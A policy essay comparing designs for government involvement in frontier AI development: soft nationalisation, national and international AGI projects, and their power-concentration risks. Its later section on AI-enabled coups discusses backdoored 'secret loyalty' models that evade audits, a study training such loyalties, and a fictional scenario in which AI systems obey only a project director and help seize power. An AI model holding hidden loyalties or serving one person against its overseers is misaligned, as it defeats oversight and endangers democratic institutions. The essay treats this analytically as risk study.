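In 2024, other researchers proposed the soft nationalisation thesis as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led AGI project. They predicted that the US government would respond to growing national security concerns by gradually gaining control over AI companies without owning them, and that it would fully nationalise them only as a last resort. It might begin with reporting requirements and contracts, then move on to licences for large training runs, limits on who may use a model, or government appointees on company boards.

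The thesis rests on two main arguments. First, a takeover would be very difficult, because American policymakers generally trust private competition and some frontier developers are part of companies worth over a trillion dollars, whose shareholders would fight back. Second, a takeover would be unnecessary, because the government could meet most of its security goals by combining weaker measures. The thesis is a forecast, so someone can accept it and still think soft nationalisation would be a bad idea.

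The table compares the main US measures with the five decision rights.

| Measure | Basis | Right it affects | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, 2023–25 | Law | None directly; it gave officials information | Legal penalties |
| 30-day early access | Voluntary | Release, indirectly | Official displeasure |
| Fable 5 restriction | Unclear | Access and release | Unclear |
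| "All lawful uses" term | Contract | Access | Losing the contract, and possibly exclusion |
| Supply chain exclusion | Law, with a rehearing request pending | Access, for military work | For contractors, losing Pentagon work |
| Genesis Mission | Contracts and grants | What to train, for funded research | Losing the funding |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None directly; it concerns internal oversight | Bad publicity |

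The thesis is right about the overall form of government involvement. Every frontier company remains private, and officials have concentrated on access and release. As the thesis predicts, worry about a particular capability also drove several of the changes. The Cairo Review attributes much of the pressure in 2026 to Mythos, because Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous for general release.

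The record fits the prediction of steady escalation less well. The mandatory reporting that existed in 2023 was gone by early 2025, and its replacement is voluntary. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence in which governments first gain visibility into what companies are doing, then grant conditional permission for training and release, and then integrate companies into military and intelligence work. The United States seems to have started the last step before finishing the first. Anthropic has engineers working inside the National Security Agency, but no federal law requires it to report a new training run.

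The Pentagon dispute is also an imperfect example of growing government control. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he gave up influence over how the company builds and sells Claude, at least in the short run. If the episode made other suppliers more obedient, it increased the government's control over the industry while reducing its control over Anthropic. The thesis doesn't clearly explain this outcome, because it describes the state drawing companies closer.

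Equity stakes do not fit the thesis well either. It treats ownership as the final and most drastic step, but Trump was interested in shares before he had a binding system of safety tests. One reason is that shares can raise money for taxpayers even when no one is worried about security.

A deeper problem with testing the thesis is that it covers so many measures, from a single contract to control of the board, that almost any government action could seem to support it. A better test would be whether officials can stop a training run or a release when the company disagrees. On that test, the Fable 5 restriction is the strongest evidence that soft nationalisation has begun, but it was temporary and had no clear legal basis. The thesis would be much more convincing if Congress passed a licensing law.

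Some legislators still consider full nationalisation a possibility. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. In its view, a major cyber or biological incident, a military crisis or a Chinese breakthrough could lead Washington to nationalise fully.

### How China steers its AI companies

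China's government already has much of the control that the soft nationalisation thesis predicts for the United States. Since 2023, the law has required companies offering public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, which lets officials stop a service before it reaches the public. Officials can also use cybersecurity reviews and data rules against a company that causes them trouble.

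The state also influences companies through money and equipment. It can decide which companies get computing power from public data centres, which models government bodies buy, and which firms join national projects. The commission that supervises large state-owned companies has encouraged them to invest in computing and work with private developers. The current five-year plan includes public purchases of computing services and the monitoring of AI risks from development to use. A private company can ignore these priorities, but it may end up with fewer resources than its competitors.

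Chinese officials also give "administrative guidance", informal instructions that companies are expected to follow. American executives have described a similar expectation of early access. But a Chinese company has little hope of challenging an instruction in an independent court, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon twice and won once.

The state sometimes takes a small stake in a company to secure a particular right, so the size of a shareholding is a poor measure of control. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's largest AI developers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, Reuters reported at the time. The US government's stake in Intel is about ten times as large but came without a board seat.

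Chinese leaders have economic reasons not to take full ownership of AI companies. Party policy commits them to supporting both state and private business, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms. A takeover could also drive away engineers, and privileged access to state computing might not make up for losing them. According to the Cairo Review, the main risk in China is gradual over-steering, in which officials' demands accumulate until companies stop experimenting.

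A direct takeover would become more likely if one company was indispensable and refused official guidance, or if a war over Taiwan threatened China's supply of computing power. Even then, the government would probably first try tighter licensing, mandatory access and restrictions on foreign use. After a takeover, it would also have to replace the engineers who left, which is harder than compensating shareholders.

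Each government tends to see the other's companies as more under state control than its own. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security demands. American analysts often describe Chinese AI companies as effectively nationalised, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these companies are deeply involved in China's military industry. Officials on both sides can then cite the other country's behaviour to justify tighter control at home.

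## What joint public and private projects have been proposed for AI?

Several researchers have proposed more deliberate arrangements than today's mix of contracts, informal pressure and voluntary promises. Their proposals range from a single company with shareholders worldwide to a federal agency that builds AI. They differ mainly in who owns the models and who can stop a release.

### Regulated private development

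A joint project is worth pursuing only if it would be better than leaving AI with private companies and regulating them, which would be far easier to arrange. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a detailed version of the regulatory option in 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). It concentrates on automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

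They call a policy "low-regret" if it would be worth having even if the worst risks never appear. Such a policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small. It also shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that people are likely to misuse. Their recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, ways to verify agreements, society's resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy.

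They want companies to publish more about how AI is progressing, but would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management and a few related matters. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to publish how they review the risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Internal use matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it.

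Fist and colleagues would want the government to set thresholds in advance, in case automated research became dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would be worth doing.

Companies would keep all five decision rights under this arrangement, subject to the rules, and shareholders would keep the profit. It is hard for the larger designs to pass the low-regret test, because a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be an expensive mistake if transformative AI is decades away. A reporting rule would waste far less money in that case.

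### A national project

The best-known alternative is "The Project", which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers, probably set up through defence contracts. He does not expect the government to take formal ownership of the companies, which would be in much the same position as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest they would have little choice. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

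His main argument is that no company's chief executive should command superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for a long time, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changes every week, though he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

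Aschenbrenner expects the companies to get the civilian market once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing developed the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. But unlike Boeing, which had no jet airliner business to interrupt, AI companies already depend on civilian customers, and he does not explain whether they could keep serving those customers in the meantime. He also leaves open who would own the weights and how the partners would divide the profit, calling the details "a story for another day".

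Part of his forecast looks accurate so far. He expected the US government to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked something important on its own, and the attack on Hugging Face came close to that. But the companies have not merged, and six of them have signed only a voluntary accord. It is too early to judge the forecast because his deadline has not passed.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. The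 companies would build the system with government money, but the commission did not specify who would own it, hold its weights or decide whether it was safe to use.

The commission's proposal is closer to a very large procurement programme than to the Manhattan Project. It also addresses a funding shortage that the companies no longer face. Aschenbrenner gives a stronger reason for a national project, which is that it would provide a single accountable chain of command, but neither he nor the commission designed one.

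### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has centralised AGI development and recommends seven features that would make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise it.

1. Information escalation. Technical staff report on a model at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind it grows by a set amount, and whenever it shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings use a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. Staff also have a protected way to dissent.
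2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run briefly. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president can order a halt directly.
3. Board oversight. A civilian board of technical experts approves or rejects large training runs and new internal uses of a model. An act of Congress makes its decisions binding.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. An audit team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
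5. A geopolitics division. This body follows the progress of rival countries and plans for crises, such as the theft of a model, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project.
6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI, possibly using controls built into the chips.
7. An automated research plan. The board limits how much authority AI systems may have over research and how much they may speed it up.

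Under the pause protocols, developers must present a safety case to the board at four checkpoints: before training begins, after the main part of training, before any internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The developers can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as is usual for nuclear reactors.

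Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause until the science improved. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be under strong pressure to relax the rules instead, so it matters that the board would get its authority from Congress rather than from the project's director.

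Several features of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal respond to failures of the Manhattan Project. The scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 had no vote, so she wants experts to be full members of the board. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers could veto decisions. She also wants to keep the geopolitics division separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

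Her report deals almost entirely with safety inside the project. It does not settle who owns the models, what the companies receive for joining, or when the public may use the results.

### A partnership with allies

Haydn Belfield's US-led partnership, from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would grow in five phases.

In the first phase, governments and companies would agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current one. They would then build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. If the pilot worked, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every one to two years. In the fourth phase, the remaining private and national projects in these countries would join. Finally, the partnership would negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries such as China, which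 could not become members because of the risk of espionage.

Belfield models his proposal most closely on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 aircraft. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and each ally's level of access depends on what it contributes. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. In the AI version, the US government would secure land, permits, electricity and protection against spies, while chip designers, cloud providers and AI developers would supply the expertise.

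The companies would expect to profit, and Belfield thinks they should. He expects that nationalising them would cost trillions of dollars. Much of the value of the American stock market also depends on technology companies making money from AI, so no government would want to prevent that.

The weights would start out in a heavily guarded cluster in the United States. Belfield describes two ways for allies to use a finished model. They could connect to it through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model without copying it. Or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Licensing would give allies more independence, but the weights could be stolen from more places, and inspectors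 would have to check that nobody copied the model or gave it dangerous new abilities.

On the low-regret test, the design's main advantage over a national project is that it grows in stages, so governments could stop after the pilot and lose only the money spent on it. That would change in the fourth phase, when the partnership's privileged access to chips would leave independent developers to train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

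The US government would have the final say on releases. Belfield assumes that allies and companies would negotiate the division of ownership and profit before committing any money, and does not propose one.

### An international project with votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific and includes a draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium. Its author calls the details "almost certainly off-base" and offers them so that others have something concrete to criticise.

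The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four have companies that the chip industry needs. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Belfield instead counts Taiwan as a partner and excludes China.

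Members would pay for the project in proportion to their shares and receive profit in the same proportion.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it did not train frontier models without permission or attack the members. It would receive a share of the 10%, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations.

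The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone by simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its weights or choosing what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds of the votes, and the eight other founders would hold 15 between them. If even one of them refused, the United States would probably need votes from later investors.

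The votes may not work out that way, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and Forethought does not explain whether their shares still count towards the total. If they do not, and if companies buy the whole 23% and the reserved 10% carries no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78%, enough to pass any major decision by itself. The requirement to win over six of the nine founders would still prevent the United States from acting alone, but the draft treaty omits that requirement, so anyone who wanted to use the draft would have to restore it.

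The design also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover, because members' votes would mean little if another member controlled the computers. Half of the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed.

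The organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. It would attract these companies by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. A company that did not win a contract could invest in the project but would need permission to train a rival frontier model, and Forethought's proposal includes no compensation for this restriction.

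It is not obvious why the United States would agree to this. The author argues that it would keep control of most decisions while sharing the cost and securing its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, though the author accepts that this looks unlikely today. Members would have to replace the treaty with a permanent arrangement by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first.

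### A project that only does pre-training

Some researchers propose limiting a central project by narrowing its job rather than giving more parties a vote. The project would do all frontier pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. It would also test the models for catastrophic risks. The law would forbid it from doing anything else, except for the post-training (later training that shapes how a model behaves) needed for those two tasks.

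More than five private companies would then adapt the models for particular customers, build products and sell access, so competition would keep prices down. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying. Western developers would also stop racing each other to train the largest model, although a race with China might continue.

This division keeps more of the existing industry than Forethought's design does, and it would let companies compete in the part of the business where mistakes are easier to correct. But the ban would leave the project with its most important power, because it would still see every new model before anybody else and could build AI agents to help with its own research. During post-training, companies could also add dangerous abilities that the project's tests had not covered.

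The proposal doesn't settle who would own and fund the project, how much companies would pay for the models, or whether they would receive the weights or work on them inside the project's data centres. Its supporters accept that they still need to show the limits would hold.

### Keeping the companies and widening ownership

Bostrom's proposal would change the industry least. In his "open global investment" model, private companies would keep developing AI under government regulation, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The model could involve one company or several. Private investors, rather than taxpayers, would supply most of the money.

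In his single-company example, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might reserve the others for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. No country could hold more than perhaps 20%. The company would hold the weights and decide on releases, but its home government could block a product or stop further development until the company met safety standards.

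That government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make these promises believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad and give several foreign governments digital keys. The data centres would run only while enough key holders, say more than a third, kept sending a signal.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is 0.90 to 0.92.

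The comparison gives a reason to doubt that public ownership is automatically more equal. Both Gini coefficients still indicate severe inequality, and most people in poor countries own no shares. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. Using a Gini coefficient also treats influence like money, although a small shareholder has almost no say in what a company does, and buying a share does not authorise anyone to put other people at risk.

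If the US government stopped a release on safety grounds, investors might call the decision disguised expropriation. The foreign key holders could then shut down the data centres in protest, even though the model allows the government to regulate in this way. Bostrom does not specify who would settle such a dispute.

His model is at least close to the direction the industry has taken. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, so ownership may widen without any government decision. Investor protections and stricter company governance would still need deliberate action.

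### Public agencies if the companies fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders recommend full public ownership only if the two companies collapse financially. They wrote in August 2026, when technology shares were falling. They think a collapse is plausible because a frontier model loses its value within months, the best models perform similarly, and competitors give away models that are only slightly behind.

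They would split each company in two. The research side would resemble a national laboratory, with funding and oversight from Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict price rules. The public would own the models. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

Waiting for a collapse would make compensation much cheaper, but keeping the staff would be harder. They are probably the most valuable part of either company, and Google would still be hiring. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more money can leave, but an agency without its best researchers might soon fall behind.

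The plan covers only two companies, so it would not give the government control of all frontier AI. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open and transparent, but do not explain how the agency would handle a model too dangerous to share. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. None of these laboratories competes with the leading companies, and Bostrom knew of no government running a frontier project in 2025.

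### The designs compared

The table applies the five decision rights to each design.

| Design | What to train | Where weights are held | Who gets access | When to release | Who receives the profit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private development | Firm, within risk rules | Firm | Firm decides | Firm | Shareholders | Reporting duties alone cannot stop a release |
| The Project | Government-led joint venture | Secure site | Military first, civilians later | Government | Unspecified | Ownership and contract terms |
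| US-China Commission's programme | Firms, under government contracts | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Almost everything after the funding |
| Centralised project with seven safety features | Project, with the board's approval | Project | Unspecified outside the project | Board judges safety, executive decides strategic use | Unspecified | Terms for firms and the public |
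| US-led allied partnership | US government, after consulting partners | US cluster, possibly licensed bodies abroad | Partner countries | US government | Firms and partners, in unspecified shares | Ownership of the models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, by weighted vote | Encrypted parts held by founding members | Members, with limited access for others | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Investors and countries in good standing | Whether non-voting shares count |
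| Pre-training project | Project | Unspecified | Customers of competing firms | Project tests, then firms decide | Firms, with the project's share unspecified | Who owns and funds the project |
| Open global investment | Firm, within government rules | Firm, partly abroad | Firm decides | Firm, unless the government blocks it | Shareholders worldwide, after tax | Where regulation becomes expropriation |
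| Public agencies | Agency, overseen by Congress | Unspecified | The public | Agency | The public, if there is any | How to handle dangerous models |

### A model that finds software flaws

To see how these rights would work in practice, suppose a developer has just trained a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software faster than anyone can fix them. Software companies could use it to repair their products, and criminals or spies could use it to break in. Anthropic faced roughly this situation with Mythos. The three designs compared here are a regulated private company, a national project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features, and Forethought's international project.

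At a private company, the staff and managers would learn of the model's ability first. The 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act applies to safety incidents, and a discovery during testing might not count as one. Officials might then not find out until the next periodic report, unless the company told them voluntarily. In the national project, staff would have to report the ability at once if it was on the list of dangerous abilities. The board, the audit and risk teams and named officials would hear about it, and an urgent message could reach the president within minutes if the channel worked as fast as CRITIC is supposed to. In the international project, the contractor would know first, and Forethought sets no deadline for telling the member governments. This gap is serious because a government that learned of the flaws a week before the others could use them to spy on its partners.

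The private company could delay the release for as long as it liked. The government might want a delay that the company did not, but its authority to impose one is unclear, as the restriction on Fable 5 showed. In the national project, the board could block all use of the model, even internal use, until it saw a convincing safety case. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety. If the board found the model safe to operate, the executive branch would decide whether to use it for defence or for attacks. In the international project, either the United States alone or any four of the nine founders could block deployment.

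Private development does surprisingly well on early access. The first users Anthropic chose for Mythos were among the people best placed to fix the flaws, although another company might sell access to the highest bidder. Hastings-Woodhouse does not set rules for outside users, so the national project's first users would probably be government agencies. Some would want to repair the flaws, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a few secret for its own use. In the international project, countries in good standing could use only the models that the members chose to make available, so a hospital in Brazil might wait longer for help than one in Canada running the same faulty software.

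The right to appeal is weak in all three. A private company can sue if the government restricts its model, as Anthropic did over its exclusion from military supply chains, but a software maker that the company leaves out has no way to appeal. In the national project, an employee who objected could remain anonymous while a representative argued the case before three people outside the normal chain of command, and could then appeal their decision. Szilard would have been much better off with this procedure in 1945, when his petition had to pass through Groves, but it would not help people outside the project. The draft treaty for the international project provides no court, so a government that lost a vote could only complain, withdraw or perhaps use its kill switch.

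Software makers are the obvious people to add to any of the three designs. Security researchers commonly give a maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A similar rule could give the makers of affected software early access and the right to request a short delay.

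## Would a state-led AI project concentrate too much power?

A state-led project would put the most capable AI models under a government that already commands the army, the police and the intelligence agencies. This concentration of power would be more dangerous if the government also merged the country's AI developers into one, because that might leave nobody outside the project with the skills and computers to keep up with it.

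### What changes when many projects become one

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe several ways in which conducting all Western AGI development in a single project would concentrate power.

Almost by definition, the merged project would have more chips, money and researchers than any of the projects it replaced. The main uncertainty is how far ahead of everyone else it would get.

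A state-led project would also have no rivals able to expose its misconduct. Finding a hidden problem in an AI model takes expertise and a reason to look, and competitors have both. The Fable 5 restriction is slight evidence of this, since Amazon reportedly raised the alarm. But companies may exaggerate a competitor's faults, and one case cannot show how often they catch real ones.

Competition also pushes companies to sell better products to more people, sooner and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson think losing access to those models would matter far more than losing access to a good chatbot, because future AI could greatly increase what people can do. The economic argument is familiar, but the size of the effect on AI is a guess, since competing companies already hold back models they consider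 dangerous.

Finally, the project would be closer to the president, who cannot personally supervise many AI companies but could supervise one project. That project would gain access to the state's other resources and lose some of its independence. Hadshar and Davidson argue this but do not test it. The Manhattan Project is at least consistent with their argument, since Roosevelt limited discussion of atomic policy to six people, including himself.

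Only this closeness to the president depends much on the state leading the project. A private monopoly would have the same resources and lack of rivals, and a government that directed several competing projects would avoid much of the problem. The argument is therefore mainly against centralisation, and it applies to a state-led project to the extent that the project has no rivals.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably bad overall but say they could easily be wrong. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could agree with everything they say about power and still want a single project, if the project made such a catastrophe much less likely.

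### How AI could help someone seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), but mature democracies rarely have one, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Forethought argues that AI that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could weaken this protection.

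A leader could then use AI to replace many of the people who might refuse an order. This might begin without any plan for a coup. For example, an army facing a crisis might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which comes first. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

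There is evidence that human refusal to follow orders matters. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, and that this probably prevented something worse. It is still a forecast that armies will replace enough soldiers with AI to remove this check.

AI models could also have hidden loyalties, meaning that somebody has deliberately made them serve a particular person or organisation without telling their users or auditors. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so Forethought worries that a hidden loyalty could spread from one generation to the next and eventually reach military systems.

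Researchers have shown part of this in fairly small models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Audits of the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data detected it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says it is still unknown whether anyone could build a broader loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when and how to help.

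The nearest case of hidden loyalty in a widely used product is ambiguous. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk runs xAI, but the company said the behaviour was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. A model can evidently favour its owner without telling users, but this case isn't evidence of a plot. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives a reason for optimism. A hidden loyalty has to benefit someone in particular, so auditors have something definite to look for.

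A foreign government might also tamper with the AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have secret access to people inside the frontier companies by the time AI research is automated. Today, a spy who tampered with one company's model would affect only that company's customers, but if a single project supplied the whole government, one spy could compromise every agency at once.

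Forethought's other concern is exclusive access. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably let fewer employees use the most dangerous ones. A president or project director could still demand access on security grounds. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of AI workers if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Whoever controlled them would have far more help with law, propaganda and hacking than any opponent.

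Unequal access already exists on a modest scale, since companies can give officials 30 days of early access under the June 2026 order. A month's lead is probably not enough for a coup, but it would matter more if AI began to improve much faster. The claim that unequal access could lead to a successful coup rests entirely on argument, because nobody has attempted one this way.

These dangers could reinforce each other. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government centralises AI development in 2030 under a director named Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and they build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model, including those in the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. The president is the victim here, so limiting only presidential power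 would leave part of the danger in place. General Groves had a little of the same power in 1945, when he kept the scientists' petition from reaching Truman.

### Military research and surveillance at home

Critics can object to a state-led project even if they think a coup is very unlikely. Governments have special responsibility for war, policing and intelligence, so they might direct AI research towards those uses and neglect medicine or education.

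AI is already being militarised under private ownership. Forethought cites reports that Claude was used in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in the fighting with Iran. A state-led project would mainly change who decides what to train. The military now mostly adapts models that companies built for a wide market, whereas the head of a state project could have models designed for war from the start. There might also be no outside supplier able to refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

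Surveillance is a concern partly because governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and AI would remove that limit. With enough AI workers, a president could have every critic's tax and business records searched for minor offences while leaving supporters alone. Each search might be legal, but together they would amount to political persecution. American agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers, including data they might need a warrant to collect themselves. Forethought wants Congress to consider closing this loophole.

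Existing rules offer little protection. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, but officials could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Congress could write some into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass even in years when it passes little else. Forethought acknowledges that strict rules would do harm if they slowed the adoption of useful systems while a hostile country moved ahead.

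It is less certain that a state-led project would abandon civilian research. Universities lead most projects in the government's Genesis Mission, for example. But civilian leadership does not guarantee civilian priorities. The Atomic Energy Commission was under civilian control and still worked on the hydrogen bomb. A project that got its budget by promising to beat China would probably face similar pressure to do military work.

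### Power in private hands

Supporters of state leadership can reply that private development also concentrates power, and in the hands of people nobody elected. Spencer Ackerman complains that Anthropic wants regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Whether or not that summary is fair, Ackerman has a point that a private company has no special right to propose how many deaths the public should tolerate.

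Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the same worry about private power. It considers a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it effectively governs the world. A private AGI would by default answer to the company's chief executive, or to its board and largest shareholders. The chief executive might outwit or disobey the board. Companies did not design their governance to handle political power, whereas democracies have long experience of restraining it.

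A government has an army and can inspect a company or take it over. No one within the country has the same advantage over a state project. Other countries might threaten war or stop supplying chip-making equipment, but those are desperate measures. This is probably the best reason to think that private power is easier to correct than state power. But it holds only if officials notice the danger in time and are willing to act, so it is a much better argument for strong regulation than for leaving companies alone.

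Forethought still concludes that the possibility of an accidental world government makes a state-led project more attractive, if several democracies run it together. It holds this view weakly and does not claim that such a project would be best overall. This is consistent with Hadshar and Davidson's position, because a single project might be better than a company if one organisation is bound to dominate the world, but worse than several projects if that can be avoided.

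Separate companies do not guarantee separate centres of power either. A president who can threaten to exclude any of them from government work has some influence over them all. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa describe a growing fusion of public authority and private technology, citing Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. Suppliers that seem independent of each other can also rely on the same technology. If five defence companies all design their weapons with the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all five.

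This fusion also poses a problem for people who want to nationalise the companies. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) bases its case for seizing them partly on the fear that they are embedding themselves in the security state. But seizure would give their models to the government that runs the security agencies. To address that fear, a plan for public ownership would have to keep those agencies from controlling the models.

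### Promises and working checks

Law and oversight could limit the power of a state-led project. Congress could write the project's purpose and limits into law, courts could enforce them, and legislators, auditors and allies could oversee the work. Hadshar and Davidson accept that such measures could help a lot but ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was extremely powerful. They had not seen a plan that came close to answering this.

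A safeguard that rests on a promise works only while the people in charge choose to keep the promise. Another body with its own money, experts, computers or AI models is much harder to ignore. The table, which draws mainly on proposals from Forethought, shows that most safeguards can take either form.

| Safeguard | As a promise | With real capability behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on activities | The project's charter bans lobbying, political advertising and investment in the media | Other companies hold recent models and can offer rival services |
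| Courts | Judges can declare an order illegal | Military AI systems will not act on major orders without approval from several people, and a court can block them |
| Legislative oversight | The project must report to a committee | The committee has technical staff, direct access to records of AI use and control of the budget |
| Outside auditors | Auditors may question a finished model | Auditors can inspect the training data and code, with tools from another developer |
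| Allied votes | A treaty gives allies a vote | Allies host some of the data centres and can shut them down |
| Control of military AI | The systems must follow the law | Different officers command separate groups of systems from several suppliers, with a simple off-switch |

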